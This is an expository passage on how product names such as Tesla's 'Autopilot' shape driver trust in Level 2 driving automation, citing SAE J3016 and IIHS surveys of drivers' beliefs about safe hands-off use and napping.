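A misleading name can also make people less afraid than they should be. The engineers' organisation SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla sold a Level 2 system under the name Autopilot.

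In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by car insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers. The institute told them the names of Level 2 systems but not the manufacturers, and asked what a driver could safely do while using each one. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33 per cent or less for the other four systems, which had names like Traffic Jam Assist and Driving Assistant Plus. Six per cent thought a driver could safely take a nap while using Autopilot, twice as many as for the others.

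Some respondents had probably heard of Tesla's cars, so publicity may explain part of the difference. But the result suggests that a name can shape what people expect a machine to do. A driver might nap behind the wheel because she overestimates how well her car drives without her. This is a mistake about autonomy in the engineers' sense, and she can make it without thinking that the car has free will. Pauketat and colleagues warn designers that making a system seem more autonomous could lead some people to trust its advice too much and others to reject it.

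J3016 advises against the word "autonomous" for other reasons besides its hint of self-governance. The 2021 edition says that many vehicles called autonomous aren't self-sufficient, because they depend on communication with outside systems, and that even the most advanced driving system follows its algorithms and obeys its users' commands. The standard therefore prefers the term "driving automation", with the level specified. This is close to Johnson and Verdicchio's view, although the standard is meant to make engineers' language precise, not to calm the public.

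Better names would solve only part of the problem. In 2022 the same institute published a survey of about 600 regular users of one of three Level 2 systems. Of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 53 per cent said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent of those with Autopilot and 12 per cent of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The name "Super Cruise" suggests less automation than "Autopilot", but the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. Doing that every day without an accident may increase drivers' trust in the car more than any name could.
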